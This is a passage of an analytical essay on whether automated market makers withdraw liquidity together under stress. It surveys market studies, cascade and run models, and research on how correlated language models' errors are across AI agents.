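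In 121 of these falls, no more than four shares fell at once. The designated makers bought, and those owned by investment banks bought at every stage of the fall. As a group, the bank-owned makers lost an average of €2,800 per fall. In the other 27 falls, many shares dropped together. The designated makers switched to selling partway down, and the bank-owned ones did much of their selling by accepting other traders' bids. Slower traders did the buying. Prices overshot by 0.78% before recovering in the broad falls, compared with 0.33% in the narrow ones.

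A maker that starts selling does more than withdraw, because it adds to the pressure it would otherwise absorb. The contract did little to prevent this. It required makers to quote on both sides of the book 95% of the time, but they could do so at any price, and they had to quote the best price for as little as 10% of the time. Bellia and colleagues estimate that each of the two groups of designated makers earned €25 to €30 per fall in rebates from the exchange. In their interpretation, makers treat a fall in one share as a sign that somebody needs cash, and a fall in many shares as a sign that the sellers know something the makers don't.

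The 27 broad falls are a weak sample, however, because they all happened on two days. Fourteen shares fell on 17 April 2013, when the French government announced new austerity measures, and thirteen on 3 September, for no reason the economists could identify. Shares that fall together on one afternoon are closer to one observation than to fourteen. The French result is credible mainly because Brogaard and colleagues found the same pattern using another definition of an extreme move.

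The Indian data fit the pattern less well. When Raman and colleagues isolated market-wide stress, they found that algorithms cut their supply by 13%, compared with 21% for all kinds of stress. If the breadth of the stress were the main cause, the market-wide figure should be larger. But they also found that algorithms cut their supply of a calm share by about 5% while another share was in an extreme state, so withdrawal spread from one share to another.

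Very short moves are another exception. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 1.5-second crashes in 74 NASDAQ shares between 2008 and 2010. They describe the fast traders' behaviour as ambiguous overall, but under one definition of a crash, these traders clearly made the fall worse. That is contrary to what Brogaard and colleagues found over ten seconds.

None of this shows that market makers move together, because a group's total can fall when one large firm leaves. Anand and Venkataraman used Toronto data that tracked individual makers, and found that the makers scaled back in unison when conditions were unfavourable. The liquidity the makers supplied rose and fell together, both within one share and across shares. Poor trading profits and higher risk drove these retreats. Volatility alone did not drive these makers out, nor did it drive out proprietary algorithms in India, so a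 study that equates stress with volatility can miss a retreat.

### Problems in comparing algorithms with people

Most of these results measure a group's share of trading, which can fall even when the group trades more than before, as happened to the fast accounts in the flash crash. In the Indian data, algorithms' share of the supply fell by 21%, but if total volume in those intervals was more than about 27% above normal, they supplied more than usual. The groups' shares also add up to 100%, so when algorithms' share of trading drops by eight percentage points, the share of people trading by hand must rise by eight, even if those people haven't changed their behavior. Depth, which Nawn and Banerjee measured, is the better guide to whether offers have left the book.

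The studies also classify traders by their accounts, which show only roughly what the traders do. The Indian exchange marks an algorithm that makes markets the same way as one that sells shares for a pension fund. The first oil study selected its electronic market makers by how heavily they traded during the months it examined, so it may have left out makers that stayed away for much of that time. The follow-up corrected this by classifying each trader on the previous month's behaviour. In the French records, a bank can appear as a designated market maker, a trader for its own account and a broker for clients, so a transfer between its desks can look like one kind of trader abandoning another.

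Stress is hard to define separately from the withdrawal it is supposed to cause. Raman and colleagues count a wide spread as stress, but spreads also widen when market makers leave. If a software fault stopped every algorithm for an hour on a quiet day, the spread would widen, the hour would be counted as stressful, and the data would appear to show algorithms withdrawing under stress. Their figures suggest that withdrawal does contribute to stress. In the Indian shares, a fall of one standard deviation in the algorithms' supply raised the odds of an extreme interval five minutes later by at least 30%, after allowing for conditions at the time. The Cushing shortage is valuable because it avoids this circularity.

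The French study has a related difficulty, because its sample leaves out episodes in which market makers absorbed a wave of selling and so prevented a steep fall in price. To check for this, Bellia and colleagues examined the 0.1% of moments with the heaviest selling pressure, whether or not the price had collapsed. Designated market makers were often selling in those moments too. Where the price held, slower traders had put up much more money. This suggests that whether heavy selling led to a steep fall depended more on the slower traders than on the designated market makers.

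No study can observe what people would have done in the same market without algorithms. *Man vs. Machine* instead uses data from May 2006, before the exchange allowed algorithms. In that month, institutions supplied more liquidity in extreme intervals, whereas by 2012 even those trading by hand supplied less. Faster competitors might have made people more cautious, in which case the hand traders of 2012 are a poor guide to how people would trade without algorithms. Other changes between 2006 and 2012 might also explain the difference.

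Human traders have a mixed record in markets without algorithms. Raman and colleagues note that floor traders in New York and NASDAQ's dealers both stopped trading in the crash of 19 October 1987. Kozhan and colleagues studied India's market in 2006 and found that extreme price moves were already more likely when voluntary market makers held large and similar positions. They also say the Toronto data come from a time without algorithmic trading, but Bellia and colleagues describe the Toronto makers as high-frequency traders. If Kozhan and colleagues are right, the Toronto data, which are the clearest evidence of makers withdrawing together, show how people behave.

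### How much of the first premise survives

The first premise, that automated liquidity suppliers leave together under stress, is too strong as a general rule. They usually stay through a few minutes of volatility or a sharp fall in one share, and some offer more liquidity. They tend to retreat when stress lasts an hour or longer, or when many assets fall together. These two conditions often coincide, and existing studies do not separate their effects well.

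The retreat is also usually modest. After an hour of high volatility, algorithms' part of the supply was down by about 9% in the oil data of 2011 and 25% in the Indian data of 2012, which makes trading more expensive but does not empty the order book. An hour of one-sided orders or wide spreads reduced it by less than 2% in the oil market. The cuts of up to half during the 2008 crisis were much deeper. Averages over hundreds of intervals can hide a few near-total exits, and the crashes of 2010 and 2025 show that offers can almost vanish. Complete withdrawal is therefore best treated as a rare outcome of broad shocks, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

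Whether people would withdraw less remains unsettled. The best evidence that they would covers six months in one market, where 16 machines competed with people under the same conditions. The premise does not depend on the answer, since automated makers could leave together even if people would have done the same. It depends more on the finding about breadth. When a maker abandons one falling share, others still have money to step in, but in a broad fall they face losses of their own.

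## Why separate agents leave at the same moment

Three mechanisms can make market makers leave together without agreement. In a common trigger, one signal or event makes many makers withdraw, each by its own rule. In withdrawal feedback, each exit worsens the conditions that the remaining makers watch, so more of them leave. In a strategic run, makers leave because they expect others to leave and do not want to be last. All three affect each maker's own decision about whether to keep quoting.

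### One maker's decision

Quoting pays only while

expected income from the spread > expected loss to better-informed traders + cost of inventory risk

*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) traces the first half of this condition to a 1971 article by Bagehot, who argued that a market maker survives only if it gains more from people who simply need to trade than it loses to people who know more than it does. It cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to charge both. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives how much it must charge.

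Suppose a share will be worth either $101 or $99, with equal probability. One trader in five already knows which, and the others buy or sell for reasons of their own. If the next customer buys, the probability that the share is worth $101 rises from 50% to 60%, because informed traders buy only in that case. The share is then worth $100.20 on average, so a market maker that sells for less loses money. By the same reasoning, it can bid at most $99.80. Each price must be at least 20 cents from $100, which is the proportion of informed traders times the $1 by which their news changes the share's value.

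Now suppose the news is twice as large, so that the share will be worth $102 or $98. The maker has to charge 40 cents a side. If uninformed traders leave when a trade costs them more than 30 cents, only informed traders remain, and the maker can't break even at any price. In this market the maker should stop quoting once the news could move the share's value by more than $1.50 in either direction. A volatility limit in a trading program crudely approximates this calculation.

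Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a shutdown sustains itself. Trades reveal what informed traders know, so when trading stops, the market maker learns nothing more and still has the same reason to stay out. In their model, a closed market reopens only when the informed traders leave or their information reaches the public by another route. They add that everyone could gain from a rule that let the market maker lose money on some trades and recover it on others. Exchanges have a similar arrangement with designated market makers.

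Bouchaud (2024) explains in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* that most trades carry little information, but a few come just before extreme price moves that wipe out a market maker's profits from many ordinary trades. Rival market makers undercut one another until the spread covers little more than these losses. A rise in volatility can then push all of them below break-even at about the same point, even if they have never seen one another's programs.

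Glosten and Milgrom assumed that the market maker has unlimited cash and can hold shares at no cost. Brunnermeier and Pedersen dropped that assumption in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). A trader who buys with borrowed money must put up part of the price, called the margin, from its own capital. They note that the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987. A maker with $15 million of capital could hold 3,000 contracts at the old margin but only 1,000 at the new one. A fully invested maker had to sell 2,000 contracts, even if it had lost no money.

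Two spirals can follow. In a margin spiral, thinner trading makes prices more volatile, lenders respond by raising margins, and market makers cut their positions, which thins trading further. In a loss spiral, a falling price reduces the capital of market makers that already hold the asset, so they sell, and the price falls again. The market can then have two stable states, and a small loss can tip it from the liquid one into the illiquid one. The margin spiral depends on what lenders know. If they can see that a price has dropped only because buyers are briefly missing, they may lower margins, since an underpriced asset is safer to lend against.

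Funding may also explain why market makers retreat more when many assets fall together. A firm has one pool of capital for everything it trades, so a loss in one market reduces what it can offer in the others. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite work by Coughenour and Saad, who found that the liquidity of shares on the New York Stock Exchange moved together more closely when the same specialist firm handled them, and more closely still when that firm had little capital.

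### Twenty makers and a common trigger

Suppose twenty market makers each leave when a measure of volatility, normally 1.0, exceeds their limit. If every limit is 2.1, none of them leave when a shock raises volatility to 2.0, but all twenty leave when a shock raises it to 2.2. An observer who had seen only shocks of up to 2.0 would have no reason to expect any of them to leave.

If the limits instead run from 1.1 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, a shock to 2.0 removes the nine most cautious makers at once, and a shock to 2.2 removes eleven. The makers still share a trigger, but they respond to it at different levels.

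So far, no maker affects any other. But a thinner order book makes prices jumpier, so each exit could add to volatility. If each adds 0.02, the nine exits after the shock to 2.0 lift volatility to 2.18, which exceeds two more makers' limits. Eleven exits lift it to 2.22, which exceeds one more. Twelve exits bring it to 2.24, below the next limit of 2.3, and the process stops. If each exit adds 0.05, the number of exits rises from nine to 14, 16, 17 and finally 18, and only the two makers with the highest limits remain.

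The table shows how many of the twenty have left once the process stops.

| Shock raises volatility to | All limits at 2.1 | Limits from 1.1 to 3.0, no feedback | Same limits, each exit adds 0.02 | Same limits, each exit adds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 2.2 | 20 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Varying the makers' limits makes them withdraw gradually instead of all at once, but strong feedback brings back most of the abruptness. Varied limits also have a drawback, because makers with identical limits would all have stayed through the shock to 2.0.

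The limits are 0.1 apart, so an exit that adds 0.05 causes half of another exit on average, which causes a quarter of another, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 exits for each original one, so the original nine become 18. Bouchaud uses the same arithmetic for avalanches in a pile of sand, where each rolling grain dislodges R others on average and the average avalanche contains 1 ÷ (1 − R) grains. When R reaches 1, the sum grows without bound. In the example, this happens when each exit adds 0.1. A shock to 1.2, which by itself removes only the most cautious maker, then causes all twenty to leave.

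Feedback can also keep makers from coming back. Suppose each exit adds 0.06 to volatility, all twenty makers have left, and the original shock has passed. Their absence alone holds volatility at 1.0 + 20 × 0.06 = 2.2. If every limit is 2.1, nobody returns. If the limits run from 1.1 to 3.0, the most tolerant makers return first, volatility falls, and the others follow until all twenty are back. Makers with similar limits can therefore stay out of the market when a more varied group, facing the same strength of feedback, would return.

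### How strong the feedback is

Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, measured part of the loop in futures on euro-zone shares between September 2016 and April 2017. They counted new limit orders at the best bid and ask, then subtracted cancellations and market orders. When prices had trended strongly in either direction over roughly the previous 17 minutes, this net flow of liquidity tended to fall over the next 50 seconds, with a correlation of about −0.3. Liquidity in three German government bond futures responded to trends in the same way, although in one it hardly responded to volatility.

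That result supports the claim that price moves reduce liquidity, but it does not isolate withdrawal, because the measure subtracts market orders as well as cancellations. The loop also does not require algorithms. Fosset and colleagues note that American shares crashed about as severely on 28 May 1962, when people did all the market making, as they did in 2010.

Fosset and colleagues then simulated an order book in which past price changes speed up cancellations. A very large book never emptied when this feedback was below a critical strength, but a crisis was certain to come eventually when it was above. Real markets have occasional crises and long calm periods, which the model can reproduce only if the feedback always stays just below the critical strength or crosses it from time to time. They also describe a different kind of model, in which an unlucky series of events can set off a crisis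 far from any critical point.

The loop also depends on how much each exit raises volatility, which was 0.02 or 0.05 in the example. *From asymptotic properties of general point processes to the ranking* (2019) estimates this for individual market makers in four assets, using their orders to calculate how volatile the price would be if one of them withdrew. The figure can be negative, because some makers take so much liquidity from others that their departure would lower volatility.

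Bouchaud reports that statistical models of market data put total feedback, the influence of past activity on present activity, at 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 means runaway growth. By the avalanche rule, average squared volatility would then be at least five times what it would be without feedback. But market makers' exits are only one possible source of this feedback, since traders who chase trends and lenders who raise margin requirements would produce the same pattern.

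### Leaving because others may leave

In a strategic run, a maker's expectations about the others matter as much as the state of the market. Suppose staying earns a maker $10 if the others stay and costs it $90 if they leave, while leaving earns nothing. It should leave as soon as it thinks the chance of the others leaving is above 10%, which can happen even if prices and volatility haven't changed. The $90 represents the loss to the last maker left in an order book, which has to buy everything that the others would have shared.

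The main models of such runs concern investors who sell. In Bernardo and Welch (2004), *Liquidity and Financial Market Runs*, each investor fears having to sell after a run but before prices recover. Suppose a run takes the price from $100 to $90, so that people who sell during the run get about $95 on average. An investor who waits gets $90 if forced to sell before the price recovers and $100 otherwise. Joining the run is better than waiting if the chance of a forced sale is more than one half. Bernardo and Welch conclude that fear of needing cash later causes the run, even if nobody needs cash today.

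*Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) models traders who each have a private loss limit. As the price nears those limits, each sale gives the other traders a stronger reason to sell too. In the model, the run starts at a single price, and the model predicts a V-shaped price path, with a steep fall and a quick recovery.

Applying these models to market makers that stop quoting is an extension, since in Bernardo and Welch the investors run and the market makers buy what they sell. Also, when a program has a fixed volatility limit, only the people who set that limit can anticipate what rivals will do. If a firm believes that its rivals leave at 2.1, it has a reason to leave at 2.0, and the rivals then have a reason to choose 1.9. A run among programs might therefore happen over months, as firms gradually tighten their limits, and look like a common trigger on the day of the crash.

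### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most informative event would remove a single market maker for a reason unrelated to market conditions, such as a software fault at one firm.

| Mechanism | When makers leave | After one maker's software fault | When makers return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common trigger | When the signal crosses their own limits, whatever the others do | The others stay | When the signal recovers |
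| Withdrawal feedback | In waves, the most cautious first, each wave after prices or depth have worsened | Others leave only if the absence makes trading conditions worse | Sometimes only after conditions have become much calmer than when they left |
| Strategic run | Before they reach their own limits, on news or guesses about the others | Others may leave even if conditions have not changed, provided they notice | When they expect the others to return |

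To tell a cascade from a single joint exit, investigators would need order records that identify each trader and carry very precise times. Programs can go through several waves of exits in less than a second, so the two look the same on a chart that shows depth minute by minute. Prices don't help much either, because any temporary shortage of buyers would produce the V shape that Morris and Shin predict and that share prices followed on 6 May 2010.

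Bouchaud reports that most large price jumps happen without any identifiable news, which suggests feedback more than a trigger from outside the market. This evidence is rough, because some shared triggers would never make the news, such as a late price feed that several firms use.

Market makers who cut their offers just before the 8:30 figures on 15 October 2014 were responding to a common trigger, because they left on schedule and came back at once. The thinning of S&P 500 futures two days before the tariff announcement of April 2025 looks similar, since no crash had yet begun that could have caused feedback. The share traders whom American regulators interviewed about May 2010 mentioned fast prices, their own risk limits and doubtful data, which fit a common trigger or feedback. The regulators did not report fear of being the last to leave as a reason. There is good evidence that triggers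 and feedback exist, which supports the second premise of the argument from markets to AI agents, but how much each contributed to any particular crash is mostly unknown.

### Equal volatility, unequal stress

Feedback can fail to show up at all in volatility, which is a natural measure for market makers and regulators to watch. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows this with a model of a crypto trading pool. The pool holds two assets and sets the price by a formula that keeps the product of their quantities constant, so each net purchase raises the price by a predictable amount. Crypto traders call such a pool an automated market maker, but unlike the programs described so far, it is a formula and cannot withdraw.

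The traders in the model are AI agents whose behaviour follows from what their designers reward. Some receive a bonus for following the latest price move, and if the bonus is large enough, the best they can do is buy after every rise and sell after every fall. Others trade against the last move. The price then changes in each period by

return = β × (direction of the last move) + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and news is random with a typical size of s. β is positive if trend-followers dominate, so moves tend to continue, and negative if traders who bet against the trend dominate, so moves tend to reverse.

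Suppose a trend-following market has β = s and a second market has β = −s. Rises and falls are equally common in both, so in each market half of the returns are news plus s and the other half are news minus s. The returns therefore have the same average, volatility and number of large losses, and differ only in their order. After a fall, the price falls again with a probability of 84% in the trend-following market and 16% in the other. A series of falls lasts 1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.2 in the second, so the first has fewer but longer episodes.

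In this example, a period with any fall counts as stress, and the feedback is as large as the news. The gap narrows under other settings. When only falls larger than s count and the feedback is 0.8 times s, episodes last 1.73 periods, compared with 1.04.

The difference shows up in serial statistics, which compare each return with the one before. Autocorrelation measures whether a move tends to continue (positive) or reverse (negative). The variance ratio compares two-period returns with one-period returns:

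variance ratio = variance of two-period returns ÷ (2 × variance of one-period returns)

It equals 1 if successive returns are unrelated, since their variances add up. It is above 1 if moves continue and below 1 if they reverse. Aldridge's formulas give about 1.58 and 0.42 for the two example markets.

An even simpler test counts how often a move has the same direction as the last one. It can identify the sign of the feedback with at most a 5% chance of error from 27 periods when the feedback is as large as the news, and from about 2,700 periods when it is a tenth as large. Aldridge also proves that no other test could do this with far fewer periods.

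The model can be compared with real market data from *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), which used hourly prices of three crypto tokens from March 2024 to February 2026. The variance ratios were between 1.010 and 1.017, too close to 1 to rule out chance. With about 17,240 hourly returns for each token, the direction test should detect feedback as small as 4% of the size of the news, if the model's assumptions held. On average, then, these markets had little or no net feedback from one hour to the next.

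Hours with losses above 2% still came in clusters, in runs that lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if such hours had been independent. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatile hours tending to follow one another, whichever way the price moves. The model rules out this pattern by assuming that news has the same typical size in every period. An average over two years could also hide feedback that lasts for minutes or appears only in a crisis. All three tokens had their worst hour at the same time, from 21:00 UTC on 10 October 2025, during the crypto crash.

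### Leaving at 0.51 and returning at 0.21

Aldridge then adds market makers that trade alongside the pool and can leave. They take the other side of the trend-followers' orders, earn a spread, and hold the resulting position for one period. Another group, the trend riders, trades in the same direction as the trend-followers to profit from their next orders.

In the paper's example, the trend-followers trade 0.3 units in each period, and a maker earns 0.2 for each unit it absorbs. The maker's expected loss per unit is 0.3 times the probability that the price keeps moving the same way, so it breaks even when that probability is two-thirds.

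Trend riders raise the probability that a move continues, and makers lower it by the same amount per unit. Makers lose money when that probability exceeds two-thirds, which happens when riders exceed the amount makers absorb by more than 0.21 units. Makers absorb 0.30 units while present, so they can tolerate up to 0.51 units of riders. Above that level, every maker starts to lose money and they all leave. With nothing offsetting the riders, the probability jumps to about 70%. A maker that returned alone would lose money, so the makers come back only when riders fall below 0.21 units.

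These thresholds measure the capital of trend riders and don't measure volatility directly. A rule under which makers return when volatility falls to some level would use a different quantity.

Between 0.21 and 0.51, the market can remain with or without its makers, and each maker's best choice depends on what the others do. A strategic run is possible in this range, but the agents in Aldridge's simulation do not form expectations about one another. They learn gradually from their own profits, which made the makers leave later, at about 0.6, and return later, at about 0.1. Trend riders also shift as a group, depending on how many there are at the start. In a version without makers, when 15% of the learning agents started as riders, under 1% were riders at the end. When 40% started as riders, 98% were riders at the end.

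When all the makers leave in the example, the average series of falls lengthens only from 3.00 periods to 3.37, because the pool continues to trade by its formula. The word "collapse" therefore overstates the damage. The makers all leave together because they are assumed to earn the same spread and face the same losses, and so share a single limit, like the twenty makers at 2.1. Makers with different costs would leave at different points. The companion study cannot test the two thresholds because it omits market makers.

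### When makers leave a calm market

Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, simulated a different kind of exit, in which market makers abandon a calm market because another market is under stress. The simulation has two order books, one calm and one stressed. In the stressed market, many traders chase recent price moves together, and one side of the book is empty about 34% of the time. Ten makers quote in both markets and fund both from the same capital, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. When volatility in the stressed market raises the margin they must post, makers that run short of capital withdraw from both books.

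When the neighbouring market was under stress, the number of active market makers in the calm market fell from ten to about 6.5, and in some runs to nearly one. This did not happen when both markets were calm. Even so, the calm market's order book hardly ever lost one side. Stress in the neighbouring market raised the share of time with an empty side by 0.016 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the Indian data of Raman and colleagues, withdrawal also spread from one share to another, but only mildly.

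The simulated market stayed stable because another group of traders posted bids and offers alongside the ten makers. These traders post around the asset's fundamental value, the price that its prospects justify. This value changes slowly, and they keep posting around it however far the market price has moved. The model also defines them so that they never leave. Novotny reports that without any of the makers, the calm market had an empty side only 3.5% of the time. Even if all ten makers had left, it could therefore have done little harm.

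To test the role of these traders, Novotny changed the price around which they post:

reference price = a × fundamental value + (1 − a) × current price

With a = 1, one side of the book was empty 70% to 88% of the time during a burst of selling. Afterwards the price returned to the fundamental value, and that share dropped to about 4%. With a = 0, the traders posted new offers around whatever price the market had reached, so nothing pulled the price back, and one side of the book was empty about eight times as often after the burst.

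Without the anchor, the market was unstable even without a burst. Some investors had bought with borrowed money and had to sell when their losses grew, and their sales set off further forced sales. One side of the order book was empty about 30% of the time, compared with 10% when a simulated seller sold the same amount without this spiral. The formerly calm market was equally unstable whether or not the neighbouring market was stressed.

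Novotny concludes that a liquidity crisis in this model is a failure of anchoring, not of market making, but is more cautious about contagion between markets. Any simulated market weak enough for a neighbour's stress to spread to it was already unstable on its own, so the simulation could not produce a stable market that became unstable because of its neighbour. Investors who borrow against the same collateral in both markets might create one, but the model does not include them.

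The two models conflict less than their results suggest. In Aldridge's pool, nobody trades on an outside estimate of value, and traders who pay fees always lose by betting against the trend. Only the makers hold the trend back, so their exit matters. Aldridge acknowledges that traders who compare the pool's price with an outside market could hold it back instead. In Novotny's market, traders who know the value never stop doing this, whatever the price.

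Real markets have such traders, but their supply varies. In the French shares that Bellia and colleagues studied, slower traders took over from designated market makers, but they put up much more money on some occasions than on others. Traders may also stop trusting prices altogether, as many firms did on 6 May 2010.

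## How alike AI agents are, and why adding more does not help

Market makers with identical volatility limits all withdraw at the same shock, whether there are twenty of them or a hundred. The third premise of the argument from markets to AI agents is that AI agents are at least as alike as trading programs. No study seems to have measured both on one scale, so that comparison is untested. Researchers have measured how alike language models are to one another and to people, mostly by asking many models the same questions.

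### What agents can share

AI agents can resemble each other for several reasons, and a firm that switches to another model provider removes only some of them.

| What the agents share | Why it makes them act alike | When firms use different providers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Copies have the same knowledge and the same gaps | Disappears, unless both products build on one base model |
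| Training data | Developers train on much of the same public text | Largely remains |
| Post-training, a later stage that teaches a model how to behave | Models pick up similar habits, such as when to refuse a task | Partly remains, because developers use similar methods |
| Prompts and tools | The same instructions steer different models the same way | Remains if the firms buy their agents from one vendor |
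| Information feeds | One late or wrong number reaches every agent | Remains |
| Risk rules | Agents stop at the same limit | Remains, especially if a regulator or an industry standard sets the limit |
| Hosting | One data centre's failure stops every agent that runs there | Remains if the providers rent from the same cloud company |

Shared hosting causes outages, not withdrawal.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the risk that many services depend on one model from the risk that different models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. Using a second provider protects a firm against a fault specific to one model, but much less against a gap that both models have because they were trained on the same text.

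Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that operators may miss this because agents that make the same mistake also agree with one another, and operators usually take that agreement as confirmation.

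### The correlation floor

Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², the average squared distance from its mean, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average error is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The bracket adds the N agents' own variances to the N(N − 1) terms from pairs of agents. As the group grows, the part specific to each agent, (1 − ρ)σ²/N, shrinks, but the remaining part, the correlation floor ρσ², stays the same.

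The effective number of independent agents is the number of truly independent agents whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these results.

| Agents | Variance of the average | Variance if errors were independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
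| 1,000 | 0.3007 | 0.001 | 3.3 |

Going from one agent to ten cuts the variance by 0.63, and adding another 990 cuts it by only 0.07 more. The effective number of agents cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 3.33 here.

The same formula applies to absences. If each of a thousand agents is missing 1% of the time, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99. The share of agents missing at any moment typically differs from 1% by 0.3 percentage points if absences are independent, and by 5.5 points if ρ is 0.3.

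### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for nine language models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time.

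Panels of people scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure, roughly twice as high. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their own majority defined the right answer and the estimate used panels of ten. Some of the models' shared errors may also be defensible readings that most people did not choose. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result, because the nine models still scored only 2.7 on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

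*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger survey of more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

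Models from the same company matched more often on the leaderboards, but only by two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested directly whether a second provider helps. They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, that probability is

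p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Among 15 models with downloadable weights, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues read these judgments from the models' internal activity. When they used a second method to read them, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

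The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A firm that wants fewer shared errors may therefore gain more from a better model than from a different one, though Kim and colleagues' finding suggests that ρ would rise as the models improved.

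These experiments count wrong answers but not agents that stop. Deciding whether it is safe to continue is also answering a question, so if agents' answers are correlated, their decisions to stop should be too, though how strongly is unknown.

### When every agent fails at once

The average correlation between agents may not show how often they all fail together. If ten agents each halt 1% of the time independently, as in the example of the ten market makers, the probability that all ten halt together is 10<sup>−20</sup>. Suppose instead that half of each agent's halts come from one shared fault that stops all ten. That fault occurs 0.5% of the time, so all ten halt together about 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 periods.

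In this example, the correlation between any two agents' halts is about 0.5, and the effective number is 1.8. Another group of ten can have the same figures but be much less likely to fail completely. Suppose faults occur 2% of the time, and each fault independently stops each agent with probability one half. Each agent still halts 1% of the time, and the correlation is still about 0.5. But all ten halt together with probability 0.02 × (½)<sup>10</sup>, or once in 51,200 periods, which is 256 times less often than in the first group.

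Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them are wrong. In Chen's data, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though with so few shared failures the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted about 2.3%. The gap between the predicted and observed rates was zero for two models and widened as Chen added more. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

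Whether every model fails a question depends heavily on the question's format. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models tested got wrong, probably because at least one model usually guesses right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that no model got right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its multiple-choice questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, and missed a correct answer given by at least one model on about 14% of the questions.

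Kim and colleagues simulated a case closer to a refusal of service. Twenty firms each used a language model chosen at random to rank the same job applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any careful employer would reject, so not all of these rejections were errors.

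### Likeness without a right answer

Agents can also act alike because each tries to match what it expects the others to do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated this strategic similarity from the built-in kind. They gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as one asking them to name any city in the world. In one condition, participants were only asked for an answer. In the other two, they were rewarded either for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

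| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The top row measures built-in likeness, and the changes below it measure strategy. The models said "1" about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. Telling the models to think thoroughly reduced the matches between copies to 45%, so part of the built-in likeness came from quick answers.

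The bottom row matters most for withdrawal, because a market is safer if its market makers do different things under stress. Copies of the same model collided almost seven times as often as people did, and copies of one Google model matched each other 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. Using different models reduced collisions from 27% to 8%, a much larger benefit than Gorbett and colleagues found for shared errors. But the stakes were trivial, and the answers date from November 2025, when several of the models were already old.

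### Agents that can see one another

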